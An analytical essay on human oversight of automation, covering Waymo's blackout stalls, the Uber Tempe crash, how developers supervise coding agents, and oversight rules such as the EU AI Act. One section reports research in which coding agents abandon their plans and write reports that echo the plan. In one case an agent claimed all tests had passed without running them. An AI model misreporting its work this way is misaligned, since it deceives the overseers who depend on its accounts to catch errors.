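Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

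Traffic jams and other drivers, not dark signals, caused some of the stops. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went ahead without a long wait. But a small share of failures can do serious harm when the cars block the road. According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one call took 53 minutes to get through.

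Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the two are connected, because the software determined when a car would request help and the company decided how many people would be available to answer. Each car's request was reasonable on its own, but the company also needed a plan for hundreds of cars requesting help for the same reason at the same time.

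A small example shows how quickly the waits can grow. Suppose ten helpers each need an average of 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

Average wait = chance that all helpers are busy × time per request / (helpers on duty − average number busy)

At 10 requests a minute, five of the ten helpers are busy on average, and the chance that all ten are busy is about 3.6%. At 18 requests a minute, nine are busy on average and that chance rises to 67%.

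| Requests per minute | Average number of helpers busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 seconds |
| 18 | 9 | 20 seconds |
| 24 | All 10 | Keeps growing, to 6 minutes after half an hour |

An 80% increase in requests makes the average wait about a hundred times longer. Above 20 requests a minute, the wait has no stable average. At 24 a minute, the queue grows by 4 requests each minute and reaches 120 after half an hour. Even if requests then dropped back to 10 a minute, the helpers would need another 12 minutes to clear it. In practice, the queue would eventually level off because a waiting car sends few new requests, but by then many cars would be blocking the road.

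The same example suggests that reducing questions can work as well as hiring more people. If the cars could answer half the questions themselves, the ten helpers would get 12 requests a minute instead of 24, and the average wait would fall to less than a second. Waymo chose this kind of remedy and can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

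These changes address the cause of this surge, but an earthquake or flood might produce different questions. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, also points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers who deal with each car separately may answer quickly and still fail to clear the jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

The power cut also exposes a gap in the methods robots use to decide when to ask for help. KnowNo and similar systems base the decision on the robot's uncertainty, and they were tested on the assumption that someone is available to answer. When many machines share a few helpers, each question delays the others. The threshold for asking should therefore rise as the queue grows, provided that the machine has a safe alternative. Waiting at a dark intersection is not always safe, because the car may be blocking an ambulance.

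### The test car in Tempe

Uber's test cars in 2018 used a different arrangement, in which a person sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds:

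| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with the woman now in plain view ahead | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a crash is imminent, but suppresses braking for 1 second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, too late to avoid a crash by braking | Looking ahead |
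| 0.02 | Travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The car tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object without using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

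Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking by one second to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. They also designed the car not to brake hard if this would only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The car therefore relied on the operator to intervene, but it gave no warning when it determined that a crash was imminent. Its audible alert came only when the delay ended, about 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for a person to respond.

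An attentive operator could have acted without waiting for the car. The NTSB calculated that someone watching the road would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and had looked down for nearly a third of it.

The investigation also includes an estimate, rare in a case report, of what a machine would have done in the person's place. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest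 in the result, but the system also avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly in an independent test on a closed track.

Uber had also weakened human oversight of its cars. Each car originally carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record information about the system. About five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to one person, who had to look away from the road at times to use a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The operator in the crash had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance reward the previous quarter.

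### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge had described this trap in *Ironies of Automation*, 35 years before the crash. When designers leave people to handle whatever the machine can't, the operator's main job becomes watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Taking over also requires skill, which fades when the machine does the everyday work. (Software developers who rely on AI agents may face the same problem.)

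The operator supervising Uber's car in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing automation failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

As a result, part of the benefit of a better machine can disappear. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 100 and the operator catches 90% of them, so 1 trip in 1,000 goes wrong. If engineers reduce the car's mistakes to 1 trip in 1,000, but the operator now catches only 20%, then 0.8 trips in 1,000 go wrong. Making the car ten times safer has reduced the failures by only 20%. These figures are invented, and real operators may not become inattentive so quickly, but the example shows why an organisation can't assume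 that the catch rate it measured on an early version will still apply to a later one.

The Tempe crash fits part of Bainbridge's argument better than the rest. The operator had been streaming the show from the start of the trip, so fading attention during that trip can't explain the crash, even though it happened after about 19 minutes of autonomous driving, close to the FAA's recommended 20-minute limit on pure monitoring. A shorter shift might not have helped. Complacency that built up over the 73 earlier trips is a more plausible explanation. The NTSB calls the distraction a typical effect of such complacency, but one case can't establish whether this operator would also have watched a show while driving an ordinary car.

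Looking at the road is also not enough if the person has lost track of the situation. People who have left a task to automation are worse at taking it over when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a program that gave advice on navigation decisions. When the program failed, people with less situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness, and the researchers attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following it.

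The factory experiment by Gombolay and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this effect. People made about three times as many errors about their team's current tasks when the robot allocated all the work as when they shared the allocation. People in a factory could take a minute to catch up, but the operator in Tempe had one second to recognise the woman, judge her path and steer.

By design, remote helpers see nothing of a trip until a request arrives. This is less dangerous than Uber's arrangement because Waymo's cars do not depend on the helpers to prevent a collision. But it may make errors like the one in Austin more likely, because the helper has to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds. It might help to send helpers a few seconds of video from before the request, and to require a second opinion when a wrong answer could endanger children.

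When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sent an alert whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and began to remove the delay from its own. Because Uber made these changes together, no one can tell from its experience how much each one helped. Only the braking changes would still work if the operator stopped paying attention.

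## How people oversee software agents at work

Uber told its test operators to watch the road throughout every trip, whereas developers who use coding agents mostly choose how closely to supervise them and can change that with a single setting. The companies that supply these agents can see from their records what users choose, but can learn much less about how carefully users are watching.

### From approving to interrupting

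Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default it asks for approval first, but users can switch to full automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used these options in late 2025 and early 2026.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

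The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was gradual, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, which suggests the figure also depends on who is using the product.

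Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving an agent's actions (being "in the loop") to monitoring them (being "on the loop"). New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company's own staff fit the account only partly. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which looks more like growing trust in a better tool than growing vigilance.

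The pattern among customers could have several other explanations. For example, the interruption rates cover all sessions together, so the increases in automatic approval and interruptions may come from different people. Some experienced users might approve everything without looking, while others interrupt constantly. An interruption rate for automatically approved sessions alone would help settle this.

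People who disliked or distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The comparison includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start.

Experienced users may also choose different tasks. If they have learned which jobs are easy enough to hand over, they could use automatic approval more often without becoming less careful about any particular job. Anthropic suggests that they may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input and explain some of the interruptions. Because the product starts with manual approval, part of the increase in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting they already wanted.

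Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users' reasons are split the same way, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

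Some oversight comes from the agent's questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

### Approval fatigue

People with approval fatigue have seen so many requests that they click "approve" without checking whether the action is safe. Long hours probably make this worse. In a later study by Anthropic, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week.

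Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A careful user would accept just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone does not prove inattention.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for signs of fatigue in how long people take to review requests. If someone spends less and less time on each request but approves the same share, or spends no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, their attention may be slipping. Practice can also make people faster, so these signs justify a closer look but don't prove that attention has slipped.

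Fatigue could also produce the pattern in Anthropic's data. A user who is tired of prompts switches them off and then has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Switching the prompts off removes little protection if the user had already stopped reading them, but much more if the user was still catching mistakes.

A better remedy may be to ask people for approval less often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, which other companies use to build on its models, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking only about those would leave eight requests per thousand actions. This depends on software recognising irreversible actions reliably, and even then a reversible mistake can still do harm before anyone notices it.

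The same data suggest that people are less involved in more complex tasks. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### What developers say they do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

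The developers began overseeing the agent before they gave it a task. They wrote standing instructions about the project and set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this setup, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

They then drafted and revised a plan with the agent, broke the job into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. One developer had learned not to leave everything to the agent after it made a technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere. But developers found it hard to know how much detail to give, because agents often missed requirements that seemed obvious to a person.

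Developers rarely monitored the agent as it worked. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and they noticed trouble from rough signs such as an unusually long run. Redirecting an agent midway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers said much more about reviewing the finished work. One read and approved every line of serious code, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code, and after each correction they had to review all of it again in case the agent had changed something else.

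Live monitoring was rare, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users become monitors. The developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to watch, and habits may have changed in the following months. People can also interrupt an agent without monitoring it. A developer might return from another task, see that the agent is still running and stop it. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore come from people who check in occasionally.

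To save time on review, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

Testing is the most defensible of these, because a test can fail even when the code looks convincing. But tests cover only what their author thought of, and the agent often writes them. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the wrong code and a test that expects the wrong result. One developer proposed that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would not need to look at the code. They would then oversee the tests instead, which may not be less work.

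Trusting an agent seems riskiest when the person overseeing it doesn't know the subject well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but this check helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

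Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. But the researchers did not inspect the developers' code, so the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers were heavy users, mostly at well-funded companies. The researchers had asked them what they did before, during and after a task, which partly explains why the answers fall into these stages.

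### When agents abandon their plans

An agent's plan is a poor guide to its finished work if the agent did not follow it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* examined this in 5,851 real coding sessions by comparing the agent's stated plan, its final report to the user, and a log of its actions that was recorded automatically rather than written by the agent.

The researchers sorted the steps in each record into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. They then measured how far the agent had departed from its plan:

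Divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

If an agent plans to read a file, change it and run a test, but only reads and changes the file, two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is 1/3. Divergence averaged 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

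These figures are rough. A language model picked out the planned steps, and in a manual check, about a fifth of them were not in the agent's text. These errors could make agents seem to follow their plans less closely than they did. The six broad types could have the opposite effect, because reading the wrong file still counts as a planned read.

The agents' final reports mentioned, on average, about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. This is not a fault in itself, since any readable report has to leave out most of the log. More worrying, the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). Some of this correlation may arise because both measures use the same plan and log, although controlling for the length of the records barely changed it.

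One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. A developer who takes passed tests as proof should therefore check the test output, not the agent's description of it. Comparing the report with the plan would not help, because both may include a step that never happened.

An agent can be right to abandon its plan, for example if it reads the code and finds that a planned change is unnecessary. Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is only partly reassuring, because developers correct the errors they notice, and they have less reason to look for errors when the agent's report matches the plan. The plan-editing experiments showed that agents can fail even with a perfect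 plan, so the result still needs checking after a person approves the plan.

### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Careful checking takes skill as well as time, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the use of agents erodes that skill. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To oversee an agent, a person needs to stay attentive, know what the agent is doing and understand the task well enough to recognise a mistake.
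2. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, and they do less of it when they use agents.
3. More capable agents therefore leave people less able to intervene, especially in rare and difficult cases.
4. Companies use signals such as user approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve work that merely sounds convincing, training may produce more of it and make oversight harder still.

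They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Most of the argument applies Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents. The fourth step adds a feedback loop through training.

The evidence is strongest that people who leave work to automation temporarily lose track of it, as also happened in the factory experiments. There is much less evidence that overseeing software agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that followed such overseers for months and measured whether they caught fewer errors.

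Some of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. An observational study of colonoscopies looked at doctors' skills after exposure to AI. It is relevant because it concerns experts, but its design can't easily rule out other causes. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may only mean the writing took less effort, and it does not show that they became worse at judging anyone's work.

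The evidence from software is more limited than it appears. Some of it is personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues are more systematic, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not independent support. The interviewees also mostly described how hard it is to read code they hadn't written, which one compared to reading someone else's handwriting. Developers have the same problem with colleagues' code.

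The slogan also doesn't distinguish between using an agent and overseeing it. Developers who read every line and work out why it is there are still practising, and may even learn something, unlike those who approve code without reading it. Skill loss may therefore depend on how people oversee agents as well as how much they use them. Developers who stop writing code will probably get worse at writing it, but how much worse they will get at finding errors is unknown. Researchers could test this by giving developers code with known faults before and after several months of using agents, and comparing their results with those of developers who kept writing their own code.

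Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but rapid change also weakens their case, since findings about earlier tools may not apply to current agents.

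Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but will not solve the problem on their own. They point out that people need critical judgement to use an explanation, and that no screen design can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of relevant skills. Their argument is convincing, particularly since an interface designed for reviewing Magentic-UI's work barely improved people's accuracy.

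Critics may argue that agents with better-aligned goals will need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of tired users could reward the wrong behaviour. This feedback loop is the most speculative part of their case, because they do not measure it. Developers can also train coding agents on whether the agents' code passes tests, which does not depend on how alert a user is.

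### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. The table groups the main ones and lists the most likely drawback of each.

| Aim | Example | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make people think first | Record your own decision before seeing the agent's | Slower work that users may dislike |
| Save attention | Review a finished unit of work instead of every step | Errors come to light later |
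| Measure attention | Plant known errors and see who catches them | Surveillance of staff |
| Keep skills | Do the task regularly without AI | Lost output |
| Prevent tiredness | Take breaks, rotate tasks and share long shifts | More reviewers |
| Fix the incentives | Remove output targets, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approval | Harder in small teams |

They recommend combining several of these but have not tested the combination on people who oversee agents. Planted errors seem the best place to start, because they would show an organisation whether it has a problem. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of threats into baggage X-rays. In software, someone would have to keep track of the planted errors and, before the code went into use, remove any that reviewers missed.

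Breaks can restore a tired reviewer's attention but not a skill that has faded over a year. Practising without AI is the most direct remedy for a faded skill, though it is unclear how much practice would be enough. An organisation could start with the skills it would need if the agent failed, so that developers do not spend hours practising skills they will never need.

### How much steering agents still need

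Even at the leading AI companies, agents often need human help. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI may still have written most of the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers then review it.

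The 88% figure does not measure how much help each change needed, which could range from a one-line hint to a rewrite. It is also compatible with a large contribution from AI. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considers AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress.

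OpenAI measures how often agents finish research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the figure for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figure for longer tasks.

| Estimated time for a person | Done unaided, March 2026 | Done unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
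| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. These estimates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents. They understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, but overstate how much of the whole job agents could do if researchers hold back work they expect to go wrong.

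People also make decisions that these rates leave out. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. We can't compare OpenAI's 46% directly with Google DeepMind's 88%, because one counts whole tasks and the other counts code changes.

As agents speed up code writing, review takes up a larger share of the total time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a job takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the job takes three hours instead of ten, and review accounts for two of them. Halving the review time would then save as much as eliminating the writing, which creates a strong incentive to take shortcuts in review.

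As with driverless cars, reviewers may also be least alert on the work that agents do best. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents' success rates at OpenAI ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

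## Responsibility and the rules that require human oversight

An organisation may want a person to approve an AI agent's work so that someone can answer for the result, even if reviewers miss many errors and the check does not improve the plan. This reason for oversight applies only if the person can make a real decision, and the rules that require oversight differ in how far they ensure that.

### The argument from responsibility

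The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a decision causes serious harm, someone must answer for it.
2. A machine can't answer for it.
3. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the knowledge to judge it, the authority to change it and enough time to do so.
4. Therefore, a person with knowledge, authority and time must make any decision that could cause serious harm.

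Answering for a decision means explaining it, accepting blame or punishment if it was wrong, and making amends. A planner can list the reasons for a decision, but it has nothing to make amends with, and switching it off doesn't punish anyone. The third premise rests on ordinary fairness, in the same way that we don't blame a security guard for failing to search a room the guard had no key to.

Organisations can easily keep a person in the decision but neglect the conditions that make it fair to hold that person responsible. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve 200 delivery plans in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes ten minutes. The dispatcher can check 48 plans and has to approve the other 152 without a proper check. If one of those causes an accident, the company has the dispatcher's signature, but by the third premise it can't fairly hold the dispatcher responsible. The same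 is true of a reviewer who sees only a summary, or who has no power to reject a plan.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. Someone could answer for the decision to use the planner, even if nobody approves each plan. Waymo's driverless cars make most of their decisions without human input, but an injured person can still sue the company. The argument therefore supports giving a person real control over some important decision, such as which goals and limits to set or whether to deploy the system.

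Responsibility is still hard to assign if nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because blaming whoever deployed the system may be as unfair as blaming the dispatcher. The gap is smaller if the organisation knew the system was unpredictable and used it anyway. Compensation is easier to arrange than blame, because the law can make a company pay for harm even if no individual is proved to be at fault.

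### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The Act assigns duties to providers, who develop the systems (*Article 14*), and to deployers, who use them (*Article 26*). The table compares these duties with the three conditions in the argument from responsibility.

| The overseer needs | Provider must enable the overseer to | Deployer must choose people with |
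|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | The necessary competence and training |
| Authority | Ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely | The necessary authority |
| Time | No explicit duty | No explicit duty, though "necessary support" might cover it |

The articles do not require deployers to give human overseers enough time to review plans, which is a serious gap. A deployer could train the dispatcher well, provide a stop button and still assign 200 plans a shift. A regulator might decide that this is not effective oversight, but the articles set no limit on workload.

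Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement is modest, because people can know about the bias and still have it. Neither article requires evidence that the overseers catch errors.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each would miss a false match 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time, but the second check would add much less if the same misleading image fooled both. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom.

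Article 26 adds duties that help people establish afterwards who was responsible. Deployers must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must suspend use if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

Some planning systems probably fall under these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A factory planner that timed each worker and assigned tasks accordingly, as in the 2015 experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, might qualify. A coding agent that only helps a developer write software usually would not.

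The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU law already regulates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists both new dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists systems used in employment, education and migration among the stand-alone systems. The amendment did not change the deployers' duty to appoint competent overseers, as the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

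Many organisations may need the extra time. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who is assigned to oversee a system, but not whether they have the skill or time to do it.

### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

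The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the type of target and the length of the mission. The drone operators in the experiments by Cummings and colleagues chose where to search in much the same way, but they also had to approve every weapon launch. The directive leaves "appropriate" open, so the level of judgement can vary with the weapon and the situation. That flexibility makes sense for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because a person has no time to judge each one. It also makes the rule hard to enforce, because almost any arrangement involves some human judgement.

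The directive puts much of the responsibility on people who make decisions before a strike. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the military must test them in realistic conditions. Those officials have more time than an operator under attack, so they may be better placed to answer for what the weapon does. But they can't know the circumstances of a particular strike, which the commander on the day may know.

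International rules are less advanced. In November 2026, the countries that belong to a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide how to continue their talks on autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the meeting ended without a mandate for a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

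*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes an earlier, stronger proposal, a draft plan for 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what a large majority supports.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

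In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues against relying on rules that require human oversight. Green finds that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable because officials can promise that a person will catch its mistakes.

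The second problem, which is worse than having a useless check, is that the promise of oversight can lead an agency to use a system it would otherwise reject. Suppose an agency would reject a benefits algorithm that wrongly refuses 10% of applicants, but adopts it with a reviewer because it expects the error rate to fall to 2%. If the reviewer catches only one error in ten and overturns no correct decisions, the rate is still 9%. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's warning that oversight policies also let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

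Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages:

1. The agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work.
2. The public must be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval.

For instance, before buying the system, the benefits agency could give its reviewers 100 past cases, 20 of which contain errors. If the reviewers found only two of the errors, the agency would have to improve the check, find a better algorithm or keep making the decisions another way. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency. It also fits the argument from responsibility, because the people who approve the system can have weeks to study it and the power to refuse it.

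Mitchell and colleagues accept much of the same criticism, but they want to improve oversight by redesigning the overseer's job. For example, software could check whatever needs no human judgement. They cite Sterz and colleagues, who say that an overseer has to want to do the job well, be competent to do it and gain something from doing it well. Green's first stage allows such changes, provided that someone tests whether they work.

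Another reply is that reviewers can do more than catch errors. They can hear an appeal, explain a refusal, or make an exception the rules did not anticipate. Removing them because they are poor at detecting mistakes could leave applicants with nobody to talk to. Green's evidence is a good reason not to rely on reviewers to make a bad algorithm safe, but it does not justify taking away the right to appeal.

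The public review that Green proposes is slow, and an agency may update its system many times after approval. Voters and legislators may find a technical justification as hard to judge as reviewers find the algorithm's output. Green wrote about governments, and a private company would not normally put its scheduling software to a public vote. An independent auditor could do part of the review but would lack democratic authority.

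### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues extend Green's concern to how companies and writers describe AI systems. They define humanwashing by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental efforts. A company humanwashes when it mentions a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does.

The label can also have legal effects. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation might therefore add a reviewer and claim that those protections no longer apply. The EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. A proposed EU directive on liability for AI would have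 created a similar incentive to add a reviewer by excluding systems in which a person played a role, but the EU withdrew it in 2025.

Wilson and colleagues suggest detecting humanwashing by asking whether the person took part in training the system or takes part in its decisions now. A company could truthfully claim that people had corrected thousands of its model's answers during training, but that does not protect someone whose loan application the model rejects today. If a person does take part in decisions, the next questions are what effect they have and whether there is evidence for it.

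These questions are useful, but a lack of published evidence does not show that the reviewer a company added is useless. The company may never have measured the reviewer's effect. Wilson and colleagues also go too far when they use the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to suggest that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. A better AI could improve the results of a human-AI pair even if the pair does worse than the AI alone.

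### The moral crumple zone

A person who approves a plan without the means to judge it may also get the blame if it goes wrong. M. C. Elish called this position a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with only limited control can likewise absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the system and its makers.

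The legal aftermath of the fatal crash in Tempe fits this description in part. Uber had weakened both the car's emergency braking and the human oversight of its tests. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company, which had already settled with the victim's family. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

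But the operator was also at fault. They chose to stream a television show while responsible for a moving car, and an attentive person would have had time to react. Elish's argument is better as a warning against blaming only the operator. The operator's fault does not make Uber's decisions any less serious, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

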